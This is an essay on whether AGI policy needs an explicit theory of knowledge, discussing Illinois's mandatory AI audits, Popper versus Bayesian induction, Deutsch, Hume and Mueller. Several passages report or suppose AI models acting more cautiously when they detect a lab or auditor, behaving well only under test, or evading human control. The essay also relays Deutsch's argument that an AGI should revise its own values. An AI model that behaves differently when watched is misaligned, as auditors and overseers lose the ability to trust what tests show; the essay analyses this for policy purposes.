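# Does AI policy need a philosophy of knowledge?

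## What is a philosophy of knowledge, and what has it to do with AI policy?

Epistemology, or the philosophy of knowledge, is the study of what knowledge is, how it grows and what justifies a belief. Governments have mostly made policy without taking a position on these questions. Some writers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is different. AGI means AI that matches people across all or nearly all intellectual work. No system is generally agreed to fit that description, so rules for AGI rest on beliefs about something regulators cannot yet inspect. Philosophers, AI researchers and policy writers disagree about where those beliefs should come from and whether a government has a duty to explain them.

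### One decision: mandatory audits

One question in AI policy is whether the law should require outside audits of the most capable AI models. Illinois decided that it should when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), this made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The auditor and developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

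The auditor checks whether a large developer has met its duties under the Act, but does not certify that the model is safe. Those duties are to write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". That means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or evading human control.

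Two California laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally, and OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The original bill would also stop states from adding their own audit requirements. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants to keep stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026) and may go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress has not passed any of the federal audit proposals.

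A legislator voting on such a bill needs beliefs about what today's models can do, what later models will do, and how the government will find out whether the rule works. Each of these beliefs relies on a view of knowledge, usually an unstated one.

Beliefs about today's models come largely from tests. A developer runs a model through a set of tasks, and someone infers from the results how the model will behave when the public uses it. This is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and a recent experiment gives a specific reason to worry about it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* described the experiment, by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, in September 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models'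 answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. An auditor looks much like an AI lab employee. This raises the question of whether we can learn what a model can do from a test score alone, or whether we also need an explanation of how the model produces its behavior.

Beliefs about later models are harder to come by. The Illinois audits will apply to systems that nobody has built yet. When legislators wrote 10²⁶ operations into the definition, they in effect guessed that computing power would remain a fair proxy for danger. Such guesses can quickly become outdated. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, claims in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that the computing thresholds in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, were out of date before the governor vetoed it. Two of the experts Krywko interviewed disagree about the value of sampling a model's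 behavior. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample it when nothing signals that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by random sampling, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Their disagreement is partly technical and partly about how much anyone can learn about the future by observing the present.

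It may also be hard to tell whether the rule itself works. From 2029 an Illinois agency must report every year on the safety incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the Act that it recommends. If the first report lists only clean audits and no catastrophes, the rule may have worked. But perhaps nothing would have happened anyway, or the auditors were checking paperwork that has little to do with danger. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubts that outside testers can change what companies do without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If she is right, companies might pass their audits for several years whether or not they had become any safer. It would help if someone had said beforehand what result would count as evidence against the rule.

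### Induction and the responses to it

All three problems involve induction, which means inferring general or future truths from observed instances. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies it. Inferring "the sun will rise tomorrow" from "the sun has always risen" requires a further premise, that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this premise, because nature could change course without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because anyone who argues that the future will keep resembling the past because it has so far is already using induction. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit. Philosophers have since proposed many solutions, but none is generally accepted.

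Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food on the day the farmer comes to slaughter it, because he has fed it every day before. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, compare the chicken's mistake with the failure of an AI model on data unlike its training data. They are a tax specialist and a medical AI researcher in Amsterdam, and they write as followers of Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch.

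Bayesianism is an attempt to find a way to reason despite Hume's problem. On this view, rational belief comes in degrees that obey the rules of probability and change with new evidence according to a formula named after Thomas Bayes. A Bayesian assumes, without proof, that the future will resemble the past, and builds that assumption into the starting probabilities, where other people can at least see it and object.

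Popper rejected induction altogether. In his view, called critical rationalism, knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then eliminate the errors in them through tests and criticism. Passing a test means only that this attempt to refute the explanation failed, and never confirms it. Popper was also a fallibilist, meaning he held that any of our beliefs may be wrong, however well they have stood up to tests. A Bayesian who never gives a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is a fallibilist too.

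The term "instrumentalism" comes up constantly in this dispute, mostly as an accusation. It is the view that a theory is only a tool for prediction and need not explain anything. Velthoven and Marcus give the example of physicists who tell students of quantum mechanics to "shut up and calculate". An instrumentalist would be content with an audit score that predicted incidents well, but a critical rationalist would also want to know why it did, since otherwise nobody can tell when it will stop predicting them.

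### The white swans, with numbers

The standard example of induction is the claim that all swans are white. Suppose you give it a probability of 0.5, and suppose that if it is false, half of all swans are white. You then see one swan, picked at random, and it is white.

Bayes's rule tells you to compare how strongly each hypothesis predicted what you saw. If all swans are white, a white swan was certain, so that hypothesis contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If half are white, the chance was one in two, and the contribution is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The new probability that all swans are white is the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

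0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

A second white swan raises the probability to 4/5, a third to 8/9, and ten in a row to about 99.9 percent. One black swan lowers it to zero if you are certain of what you saw. A fallibilist would allow for the possibility that you misjudged the color, perhaps because of bad light. If you misjudge a swan's color one time in a hundred, and the first swan you see looks black, the probability falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

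Popper objected to the starting probability of 0.5. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he argued that a universal law, one that covers an unlimited number of cases, should start with a probability of zero. Suppose each swan has a 99 percent chance of being white, independently of the others. The chance that a hundred swans are all white is then about 37 percent. For a thousand swans it is about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the number of swans grows without limit. Bayes's rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, no matter how many white swans you see.

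Bayesians answer that the result depends entirely on the word "independently". Treating each swan as independent of the rest assumes that no swan tells you anything about the next one, which is the very point in question. This seems right, but it doesn't justify starting at 0.5 either. Someone who starts at 1 percent will reach only about 91 percent after ten white swans, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine which starting point is reasonable. The choice hardly matters for swans, because there are plenty of them and opinions soon converge, but it matters a great deal for AGI, where there are few or no observations and the answer may depend mostly on the starting point.

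Popper also held that instances lend a law no support at all. Velthoven and Marcus repeat the claim and call it crucial. They say that another white swan does not make it any more probable that all swans are white. In the calculation above it does, so the objection has to be that the calculation fails to measure support. Popper and David Miller tried to prove something like this in *Nature* in 1983. They split a law into the part that the evidence already settles and a part that goes beyond it, which they took to be "if this swan is white, then all swans are white". Logicians count such a statement as true whenever the swan is not white, so before anyone looks, its probability is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. After the white swan it is 2/3. The white swan therefore makes the whole law more probable but lowers the probability of the part that goes beyond the evidence.

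Most Bayesians reject this clever argument because they think Popper and Miller picked the wrong part. The probability of "all the *other* swans are white" rises from about 0.5 to 2/3, and those are presumably the swans that matter to anyone making a decision.

Velthoven and Marcus add a version of the raven paradox, which they credit to the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically the same as "all non-white things are non-swans". So if a white swan supports the claim, a red pen should support it too, which sounds absurd. Bayesians usually reply that the pen may support the claim, but too little to notice, because there are vastly more non-white things than swans.

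In 1981 the philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed critical rationalists on a difficulty in their own view: if passing tests gives a theory no support, why should anyone who has to act rely on a well-tested theory rather than an untested one? Popper's answer was that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory available, though nothing guarantees that it will keep working. His critics suspect that this answer tacitly relies on induction.

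The same reasoning applies to the audit, with test runs in place of swans. If one hypothesis is that a model never helps a user build a weapon and the other is that it helps half the time, ten clean runs again take you from 0.5 to about 0.999. But if the rival hypothesis is that the model behaves well whenever there are signs of a test and badly otherwise, both hypotheses predict clean runs with equal certainty, so Bayes's rule leaves you at 0.5 however many you see. A Popperian would also give those runs no weight, because a test that the dangerous model would pass is not a serious attempt to refute the first hypothesis.

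### Two views of what policy needs

The foundations-first view is that AGI policy must rest on an explicit philosophy of knowledge. Velthoven and Marcus hold this view and draw most of it from Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch sets a different standard for AGI than most people in AI policy do. When Patel asked him in a podcast interview, *David Deutsch*, why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, Deutsch took the question to be about systems capable of every type of human cognition, including science and art. He calls people "universal explainers", able to create an explanation of anything that can be explained, and an AGI would have to be one too. No finite list of passed tests could establish that a machine is a universal explainer, just as no finite number of white swans could establish that all swans are white. Deutsch has said that regulating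 AGI before anyone knows how it will work is like regulating starships.

On the practice-first view, governments can make AGI policy on empirical and institutional grounds while the philosophy remains unsettled. Ball comes close to saying this. He grants in Hyperdimensional that "All public policy involves conjecture about the future", so he wants more confidence in a prediction before he recommends a rule with real costs. In the meantime he favors "no regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not far more capable systems arrive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is an example of the practice-first approach. It defends California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, given "profound uncertainty" about the technology's direction. Its argument is based on what regulators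 need to find out and who holds that information, not on a theory of knowledge.

Foundations-first writers make two demands that are easily confused. The weak demand is that policymakers state their assumptions so that others can criticize them, and the strong demand is that they adopt the correct theory of knowledge. Velthoven and Marcus make the strong demand when they write that decent policy on AGI "requires a sound underlying philosophy", and the weak one when they later write that AGI governance needs "an explicit philosophy which can be criticized by others".

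A regulator could meet either demand without meeting the other. A Bayesian agency that published its starting probabilities would meet the weak demand but, to a Popperian, not the strong one. An agency that followed Popper without saying so would meet only the strong demand. Ball partly meets the weak demand without appealing to a philosophy. When he opposed SB 1047, he said publicly that he would change his mind if a model could reflect, catch its own mistakes and backtrack. He concluded that OpenAI's o1 model could do this, and he came to support SB 53.

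The strong demand is hard to reconcile with fallibilism, which its own supporters accept. If any belief may be wrong, so may any theory of knowledge, and nobody can certify the correct one. A government could at most adopt the theory that has best survived criticism so far and keep it open to more. That would still rule out some policies, but it makes the strong demand much closer to the weak one than it first appears.

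In the Illinois case, the weak demand would be fairly modest. Legislators would have to explain why 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold for auditing a model, and what the agency would have to find in its yearly reports to conclude that the audits were not working. The strong demand would have required them to choose between Popper's philosophy and Bayesianism before they voted.

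## Why do some hold that AGI policy needs a philosophy of knowledge first?

The claim that AGI policy needs a philosophy of knowledge first grew out of an argument about engineering. In a 2012 essay in the online magazine *Aeon*, with a shorter version in the *Guardian*, Deutsch argued that sixty years of research had made no progress toward AGI and that bad philosophy was to blame. In 2024 Velthoven and Marcus extended his diagnosis from the people who build AI to the people who govern it.

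### Deutsch's explanation of why AGI has not arrived

The *Guardian* version, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished, begins with the claim from physics that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. The brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does, and AGI must be possible. But nobody knows how to write that program, because nobody knows how people come up with new explanations.

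Deutsch thinks researchers wrongly assume that a mind turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, whereas Popper held that a mind makes guesses and then looks for the errors in them. Deutsch compares the researchers' approach to treating infections by balancing the bodily humors. In *Aeon* he wrote that trying to build an AGI before anyone can explain how one would work is like "expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough".

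Deutsch made an earlier version of the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He criticizes the Turing test, which a program passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, because the judge has only behavior to go on. Deutsch argues that you need an explanation of how a program works to decide whether it thinks, because otherwise you can't tell whether the ideas in its answers came from the program or from its programmers.

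In the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader of the *Aeon* essay objects that probabilistic models, including some neural networks, were already an important advance. The objection looks stronger now that neural networks run every leading chatbot. Deutsch's answer, in Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, is that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." On his view, improving chatbots brings us no closer to AGI than constructing taller buildings brings us to flight. A model that produced a genuinely new explanation would presumably count against this view, but people disagree about whether any has.

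### From engineering to government

Velthoven and Marcus do not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Current AI works by induction: it fits general patterns to large numbers of examples.
2. Induction does not create knowledge. Only guessing at explanations and criticizing them does.
3. So more data and computing power will not turn current AI into AGI, which must wait for a philosophical breakthrough about how people create and criticize explanations.
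4. A law applies to everything in its scope, so a law that rests on a mistaken view of knowledge spreads the mistake just as widely.
5. Most people who debate AGI policy never state their view of knowledge, and the one they tacitly hold is probably mistaken.
6. Nobody can criticize a view that nobody has stated, or learn from the mistakes it causes.
7. So the governance of AGI needs an explicit philosophy of knowledge that others can criticize.

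Their main illustration of the first two premises is a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If nearly all the dogs in its training pictures are sitting on grass, the program may act as if it had adopted the rule that every picture with a green background shows a dog. Their medical example involves academic hospitals, which supply much of the data for medical AI and also own the most advanced MRI scanners. If most of the scans that show a disease come from those scanners, a model may raise its estimate of disease for anyone scanned on one, healthy or not.

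These failures are real, but it's unclear whether they count against induction itself. A statistician with no interest in Popper would call them both sampling problems and test the first program on pictures of dogs indoors. Velthoven and Marcus expect the objection that AI is Bayesian, not inductive. They answer that the two are "two sides of the same coin", since both let individual cases shift predictions about the future. That is true, but a Bayesian who knew how the pictures were collected would give the background very little weight and so could avoid the grass mistake. A Popperian could answer that somebody first had to guess that the grass was the problem, and that no number of pictures would have supplied that guess. I think this is the better form of their point, and it applies more to the people who check the program than to the program itself.

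Velthoven and Marcus also move rather quickly from how a machine works to what its users believe. Popper was criticizing a theory about where knowledge comes from and what supports it. A program that tracks regularities has no such theory, and they concede that their picture sorter does not strictly "conclude" anything. An official can use it every day without being an inductivist. They also argue that instrumentalism is widespread in AI because the field judges new papers mostly by whether a model beats the previous best score, but this is evidence about AI researchers and shows little about legislators.

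### What they would have governments do

For the AI that exists now, Velthoven and Marcus want people to stay at the "creative steering wheel" and to remain responsible for explaining how they use it, even when it is a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can explain. A tax inspector, for example, would still have to tell a taxpayer why the office picked her for an audit, and neither "the model works" nor "the AI told me to do this" would be an acceptable answer. Velthoven and Marcus think governments should not use any AI that prevents officials from giving such explanations.

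This rule seems sensible, but it does not depend on Popper. It also follows from the ordinary idea that officials answer for their decisions. Even if a model created knowledge, the inspector would still owe the taxpayer an explanation, just as he would if he had relied on a human expert.

Their conclusions about AGI depend much more on the philosophy. A government that accepted premises 1 to 3 would have to admit that a key ingredient of AGI is missing. Taxpayers would then ask why they were paying for AGI projects their government did not believe in. Velthoven and Marcus say the same about attempts to regulate AGI, among which they count the European Union's AI Act.

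The point about funding is hasty. If a lack of philosophical progress is holding AGI back, a government that wanted AGI could fund research on how people create explanations. A fallibilist government would also have to allow that Deutsch may be wrong, and might reasonably spend some money on other approaches.

On regulation, they rely on the comparison with starships, which they say Deutsch "recently remarked", without giving a source. He has said something similar about research. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked whether there were too few AGI safety researchers compared with the people making AI more capable. Deutsch replied that an AGI safety researcher is a bit like a starship safety researcher, because we don't know what technology starships will use, so we don't know what might go wrong with them.

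In the same answer, Deutsch called the safety of ordinary AI a "much more boring" matter, like the safety of driverless cars, where politicians argue about how much safer than human drivers the cars must be and engineers then build to that standard. So for the AI we have now, he is close to the practice-first view. He also thinks that when AGI is near it will be "imperative to tweak our laws", including those on education, so that AGIs do not grow up to be enemies of civilization.

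The starship comparison only works if premise 3 is true. If AGI turns out to be a later version of the models companies already train, regulators are more like people writing rules for the next airliner after years of experience with the last one. And even if Deutsch is right that something is missing, it may be found soon. In the *Guardian* essay he called it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". In that case there may be little time to tweak the laws once AGI looks close.

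Premise 3 also doesn't undermine most current AI law. The Illinois Act covers models that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and a model doesn't have to be a universal explainer to help with either.

One can also argue for waiting without any of this philosophy, including any view on whether machines can create explanations. In Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview with Dean Ball, Ball says "You can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of that", meaning its shape and its economics. He worries that early rules could lock in the wrong approach, such as regulating models by computing power when regulating companies would be better.

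### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Velthoven and Marcus give one real case in which they think a mistaken view of knowledge harmed the public. For many years, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit frauds and ordered many of them to repay sums they could not afford. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Velthoven and Marcus say the tax office's use of AI led to discrimination against taxpayers.

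They support this by citing a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority on how the office handled applicants' nationality. The report partly supports them. The office used a model that scored applications for risk based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch, which the Authority found unlawful and discriminatory. But the Authority also found two violations that did not depend on the model. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted, and its staff had used nationality when they looked for organized fraud. In 2021 the Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for all three violations.

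The model also had little to do with what happened to parents after the office had singled them out. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, describes how the office applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the costs herself might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would not have changed that rule. The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

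The Data Protection Authority relied on privacy law and the ban on discrimination, and seeing what was wrong took no theory of knowledge. Dutch administrative law already required officials to give proper reasons for their decisions, which covers much of the explainability that Velthoven and Marcus ask for.

The wrong also doesn't depend on any failure of induction. Even if non-Dutch applicants really had made more mistakes on their forms, year after year, it would still have been unjust to pick people out for their nationality. Suppose a tax office run by Popperians guesses that applicants of one nationality cheat more, tests the guess severely and fails to refute it. Equality law forbids acting on that guess, but nothing in Popper's theory of knowledge does.

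Still, having the right laws didn't prevent the scandal. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the tax office had treated more than 200 families unfairly, and most of them waited years for compensation. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A Popperian can fairly say that the institution was bad at responding to criticism. But the tax office already had the Ombudsman's criticism in writing, and it seems unlikely that it would have listened sooner if it had first published a philosophy of knowledge, because it needed somebody with the power to make it respond.

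### Hume against long chains of reasoning

Other writers also think that AI policy has mistaken foundations, and some of them start from Hume, who held that everything we know about cause and effect comes from experience. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A Humean therefore distrusts arguments that go from today's AI to human extinction through a series of plausible-sounding steps. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume warned anyone making plans not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", since something is sure to upset the reasoning.

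In a 2021 report on AGI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and hears each year only how much effort has gone into it and that AGI has not yet arrived. Davidson asks what probability of AGI would be reasonable for this person. He admits that this leaves out evidence about how close we are and how fast AI is improving. A Humean might object that this evidence is most of what we have to go on.

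A Humean would spend more on experiments with real systems, treat forecasts as tentative and be ready to change policy. Humeans don't have to conclude that AI is safe. If experience is our only guide, our lack of experience with superintelligence is no more a reason for calm than for alarm, and someone who is sure that the risk is tiny should become less sure too.

The warning about long chains of reasoning is also weaker than it looks. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are true is about 35 percent, which is still too high for a government to ignore. Counting the steps is therefore not enough to dismiss the argument. You would have to examine them and show that a particular step is very unlikely.

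Hume limited the warning to particular plans. In "Of Commerce" he also writes that reasoning on general subjects can hardly be too fine if it is sound, and that the general course of things is the chief business of politicians as well as philosophers. An AI law meant to last for decades looks more like a general subject than a particular plan, so it is not obvious that Hume would side with the Humeans.

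The Humean and the Popperian disagree most about current AI, which learns from enormous numbers of examples. Velthoven and Marcus take this as a reason to think it can't create knowledge, while a Humean can take its success as a sign that Hume was right about how learning works.

### AGI as a myth

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the mistake lies in the idea of AGI itself. He set out his argument in the Internet Governance Project's white paper *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) and in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the article's subtitle, he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

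Mueller finds three connected errors in stories of AI doom. They assume that a machine could have human-like general intelligence, that it would have human-like goals and a wish to preserve itself, and that superior calculation would make it powerful enough to cause the disaster. He thinks fear of extinction accounts for some of the urgency in AI governance, so if that fear rests on a myth, policymakers should focus on the digital technology that exists.

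The weak point in Mueller's argument is the step from the myth of AGI to policy. Even if "general intelligence" is a confused idea and no machine wants anything, a model could still carry out a cyberattack because someone gave it a badly worded task. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk would cover the result, and that definition does not depend on the concept of AGI. Mueller's argument counts against laws justified only by the prospect of AGI, but it does not establish how many such laws exist.

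Mueller and Deutsch would both tell a legislator not to write laws for AGI now, but for contradictory reasons. Deutsch thinks physics shows that AGI must be possible, while Mueller thinks the concept is fundamentally flawed. So a legislator who accepts that policy needs a philosophy of knowledge still has to choose one, and any standard she uses to choose is already a view about knowledge.

### When the choice of foundation matters

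The choice may not matter much for present-day AI. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who debated Deutsch in the conversation Walker hosted, calls AGI an incoherent concept, as Mueller does. But Pinker and Deutsch agreed on nearly everything about the safety of existing AI.

Pinker and Deutsch disagreed sharply about a real AGI. Pinker wants AI to remain a tool with goals that people set. Deutsch thinks this is impossible for anything creative, because nobody can say in advance what knowledge a problem will require. He imagines a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity. If its makers had left it unable to think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker replied that a machine can be free to think about anything and still have fixed goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system always has conflicting goals and must be able to revise its values, or it will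 eventually get stuck.

If Deutsch is right, the usual safety measures would be the wrong ones for an AGI. He thinks an AGI would be a person with rights, so forcing it to work for us would be slavery, and he considers a slave revolt the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that AGIs should be free to form their own conjectures. The editor of the book containing that essay notes that several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

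The disagreement between Pinker and Deutsch is a better argument for the foundations-first view than the one Velthoven and Marcus give. A law that forced developers to build fixed limits into an AGI's thinking would be a basic precaution if Pinker is right, and a crime and a danger if Deutsch is. This dispute about how knowledge grows therefore does change what the law should say. It also changes what people worry about. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how its author considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, until Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind.

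But the argument applies only to an AGI in Deutsch's sense, and he sees no sign of one. It also depends on the moral premise that whatever can create explanations is a person, which does not follow from any theory of knowledge alone.

### How much the argument proves

The weak demand follows from Velthoven and Marcus's argument even without premises 1 to 3. A Bayesian who rejects everything Popper said about induction can still agree that laws spread mistakes and that assumptions are easier to criticize when they are written down. So the case for stating assumptions holds even if Velthoven and Marcus are wrong about AI.

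The strong demand works only if people with a mistaken theory of knowledge are bound to make bad laws. Velthoven and Marcus do not argue for this, and it looks false. A Bayesian and a Popperian would both give no weight to a clean audit if a dangerous model would also pass it. Both would tell the auditor to design a different test, even though at most one of them has the right theory of knowledge.

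Premise 6 is overstated even for the weak demand. Velthoven and Marcus write that governments can't draw lessons from their mistakes without a clear philosophy of knowledge. But the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in 2019 without adopting one. Unstated assumptions make mistakes harder to correct, but governments can still correct them.

The assumptions that most need stating are usually much more specific than a philosophy. Someone at the Dutch tax office knew that the risk model took nationality into account, but most of the parents it flagged had no way of knowing. If the office had published this fact, the parents' lawyers could have challenged the use of nationality years earlier, without taking a position on induction.

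## Can current AI systems create new knowledge?

Velthoven and Marcus base their argument about AGI policy on the claim that today's AI systems, which are trained on data, can rework what people already know but can't create anything truly new. They apply this claim to chatbots as well as to systems that sort pictures. Developers train a language model to fill in missing words, so it learns to produce text that resembles its training text. People, by contrast, can have ideas unlike any that came before. Velthoven and Marcus give the example of Einstein, who replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved spacetime.

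They use "knowledge" to mean explanations that solve problems. But a system could find true and useful things without explaining them, and Deutsch accepts that such knowledge exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes the adaptations of plants and animals as knowledge that evolution put into their genes without anyone explaining it. So the claim that AI can't create knowledge could mean that it never finds anything people didn't already know, or only that it never explains anything new. The evidence on these two claims is very different.

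Their description of training is also out of date. They wrote in July 2024, and two months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained partly by rewarding successful attempts at problems. A model trained this way still starts from human text, but its developers no longer reward it only for resembling that text. DeepMind had gone further in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It's hard to say that AlphaZero only extrapolated from data when it generated the data itself. A follower of Deutsch would answer that people still told it what counted as winning.

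### Why Deutsch thinks scaling cannot produce an explainer

Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers has a hardware part and a software part, as he told Patel. The hardware part is that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory, and technology can add both. Even if some special part of the brain produced love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could do the same job. On the software side, Deutsch rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that there may be concepts we could never grasp. He thinks people differ in what they have learned and want to learn, but not in what they could come to understand.

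In a literacy survey, about a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, though they might first have to learn much of a culture that was foreign to them. This claim is difficult to test because he can attribute any failure to culture or a lack of interest.

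Patel also described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping at the handle, although it has never seen another animal do this. This looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with new surroundings, and that the same program would lead the next animal to do the same thing in the same circumstances. That can't be the whole answer, because Deutsch allows in his 2019 essay that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two copies of that program would also behave identically in the same circumstances.

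His point must be about where the knowledge came from. The cat was born with the knowledge it needed, whereas someone who invents an explanation has knowledge that neither their genes nor their teachers gave them. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether an idea in its answer was already in its training data or the user's prompt.

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also explains why he expects nothing from scaling, which means training similar systems with more data and computing power. He argues that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but can't generate new ones. He also objects to training programs to meet a goal set by developers. Since Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, he writes, every improvement in chess engines has come from focusing them more narrowly on moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI might decide mid-game to play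 for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. It would create and revise its own objectives along with its other ideas. He therefore thinks that more training toward a fixed objective would take a program further from AGI, and that developers will have to give up the method.

Evolution is a problem for this argument. Natural selection has only ever favored genes that get copied, yet it produced people. Deutsch calls our ancestors' evolution the only known case of thought beginning anywhere. He also discusses evolving AGIs in a simulated world, and objects that it would be immoral, not that it couldn't work. If a process that didn't select for explanations once produced people who can explain things, training that rewards correct answers might also produce systems that can.

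A defender of Deutsch could reply that evolution had no fixed test, since each creature's rivals and surroundings kept changing, and that it took billions of years. Both points are fair, but they show only that we have no good reason to expect scaling to work, not that it can't.

Deutsch unintentionally gives a further reason for doubt. In the *Guardian* essay that the Oxford Martin School republished, he argues that the secret of human creativity must lie in the relatively few differences between our DNA and that of chimpanzees. If so few genetic differences account for our ability to create explanations, it's harder to be sure that no training run will produce that ability by accident.

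### The Popper–Miller argument

Popperians also have a more general reason to distrust learning from data. They believe that evidence never supports a theory. Popper and Miller (1983) set out a general argument for this view in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, and splitting the white-swan law into two parts was one case of it. They admitted that such proofs had failed to win acceptance since Hume's in 1739, and that Popper had been producing them for more than 50 years.

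Call the hypothesis h and the evidence e. Bayesians can measure how much e supports h by the change in its probability, P(h|e) − P(h), where P(h|e) is the probability of h once you know e. Popper and Miller point out that h is logically the same as two statements taken together:

- "h or e"
- "h or not e", which is another way of writing "if e, then h"

The evidence e proves the statement "h or e", where h is the hypothesis, so learning e raises that statement's probability to 1. Popper and Miller say this is mere deduction. They take "if e, then h" to be everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. The support e gives h is exactly the sum of the support it gives these two statements, so any genuine induction should show up in "if e, then h".

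Before you learn e, "if e, then h" is false only if e is true and h is false. Its probability is therefore 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h|e)). After you learn e, it is true exactly when h is, so its probability is P(h|e). The change is

P(h|e) − [1 − P(e)(1 − P(h|e))] = −(1 − P(h|e))(1 − P(e))

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, so the change is never positive. Evidence never raises the probability of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and nearly always lowers it.

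For the first white swan, the formula gives −(1 − 2/3)(1 − 3/4), or −1/12, which is the fall from 3/4 to 2/3 in the earlier example. In that example, "h or e" is equivalent to "this swan is white", and its probability rises by 1/4. The two changes add up to the 1/6 increase in the probability of the whole law.

The arithmetic is correct, and the dispute is about whether "if e, then h" is the part of h that goes beyond e. The claim that all the other swans are white, which the first white swan made more probable, follows from the law and goes beyond the evidence. But it doesn't follow from "this swan is white" or from "if this swan is white, then all swans are white" alone. Deriving it takes both statements, so Popper and Miller's division leaves it out of both parts.

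This is the main reply to the argument and, according to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, the chief reason philosophers have "almost uniformly rejected" the division, as Howson and Franklin put it in 1994. Popper and Miller accepted the facts about such examples but said the examples missed the point, because none showed positive support without some deductive connection between h and e. They also challenged their critics to find a better way to identify what goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics answers that their proof is only as good as their own way of identifying it, even if no one has a better one.

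*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) goes further and argues that the challenge begs the question. Suppose the support for a hypothesis h is the support for a part that the evidence proves plus the support for the remainder. If the proved part must receive at least as much support as h, then by subtraction the remainder can't receive positive support. This holds for any measure of support, so the theorem seems to show little about induction in particular.

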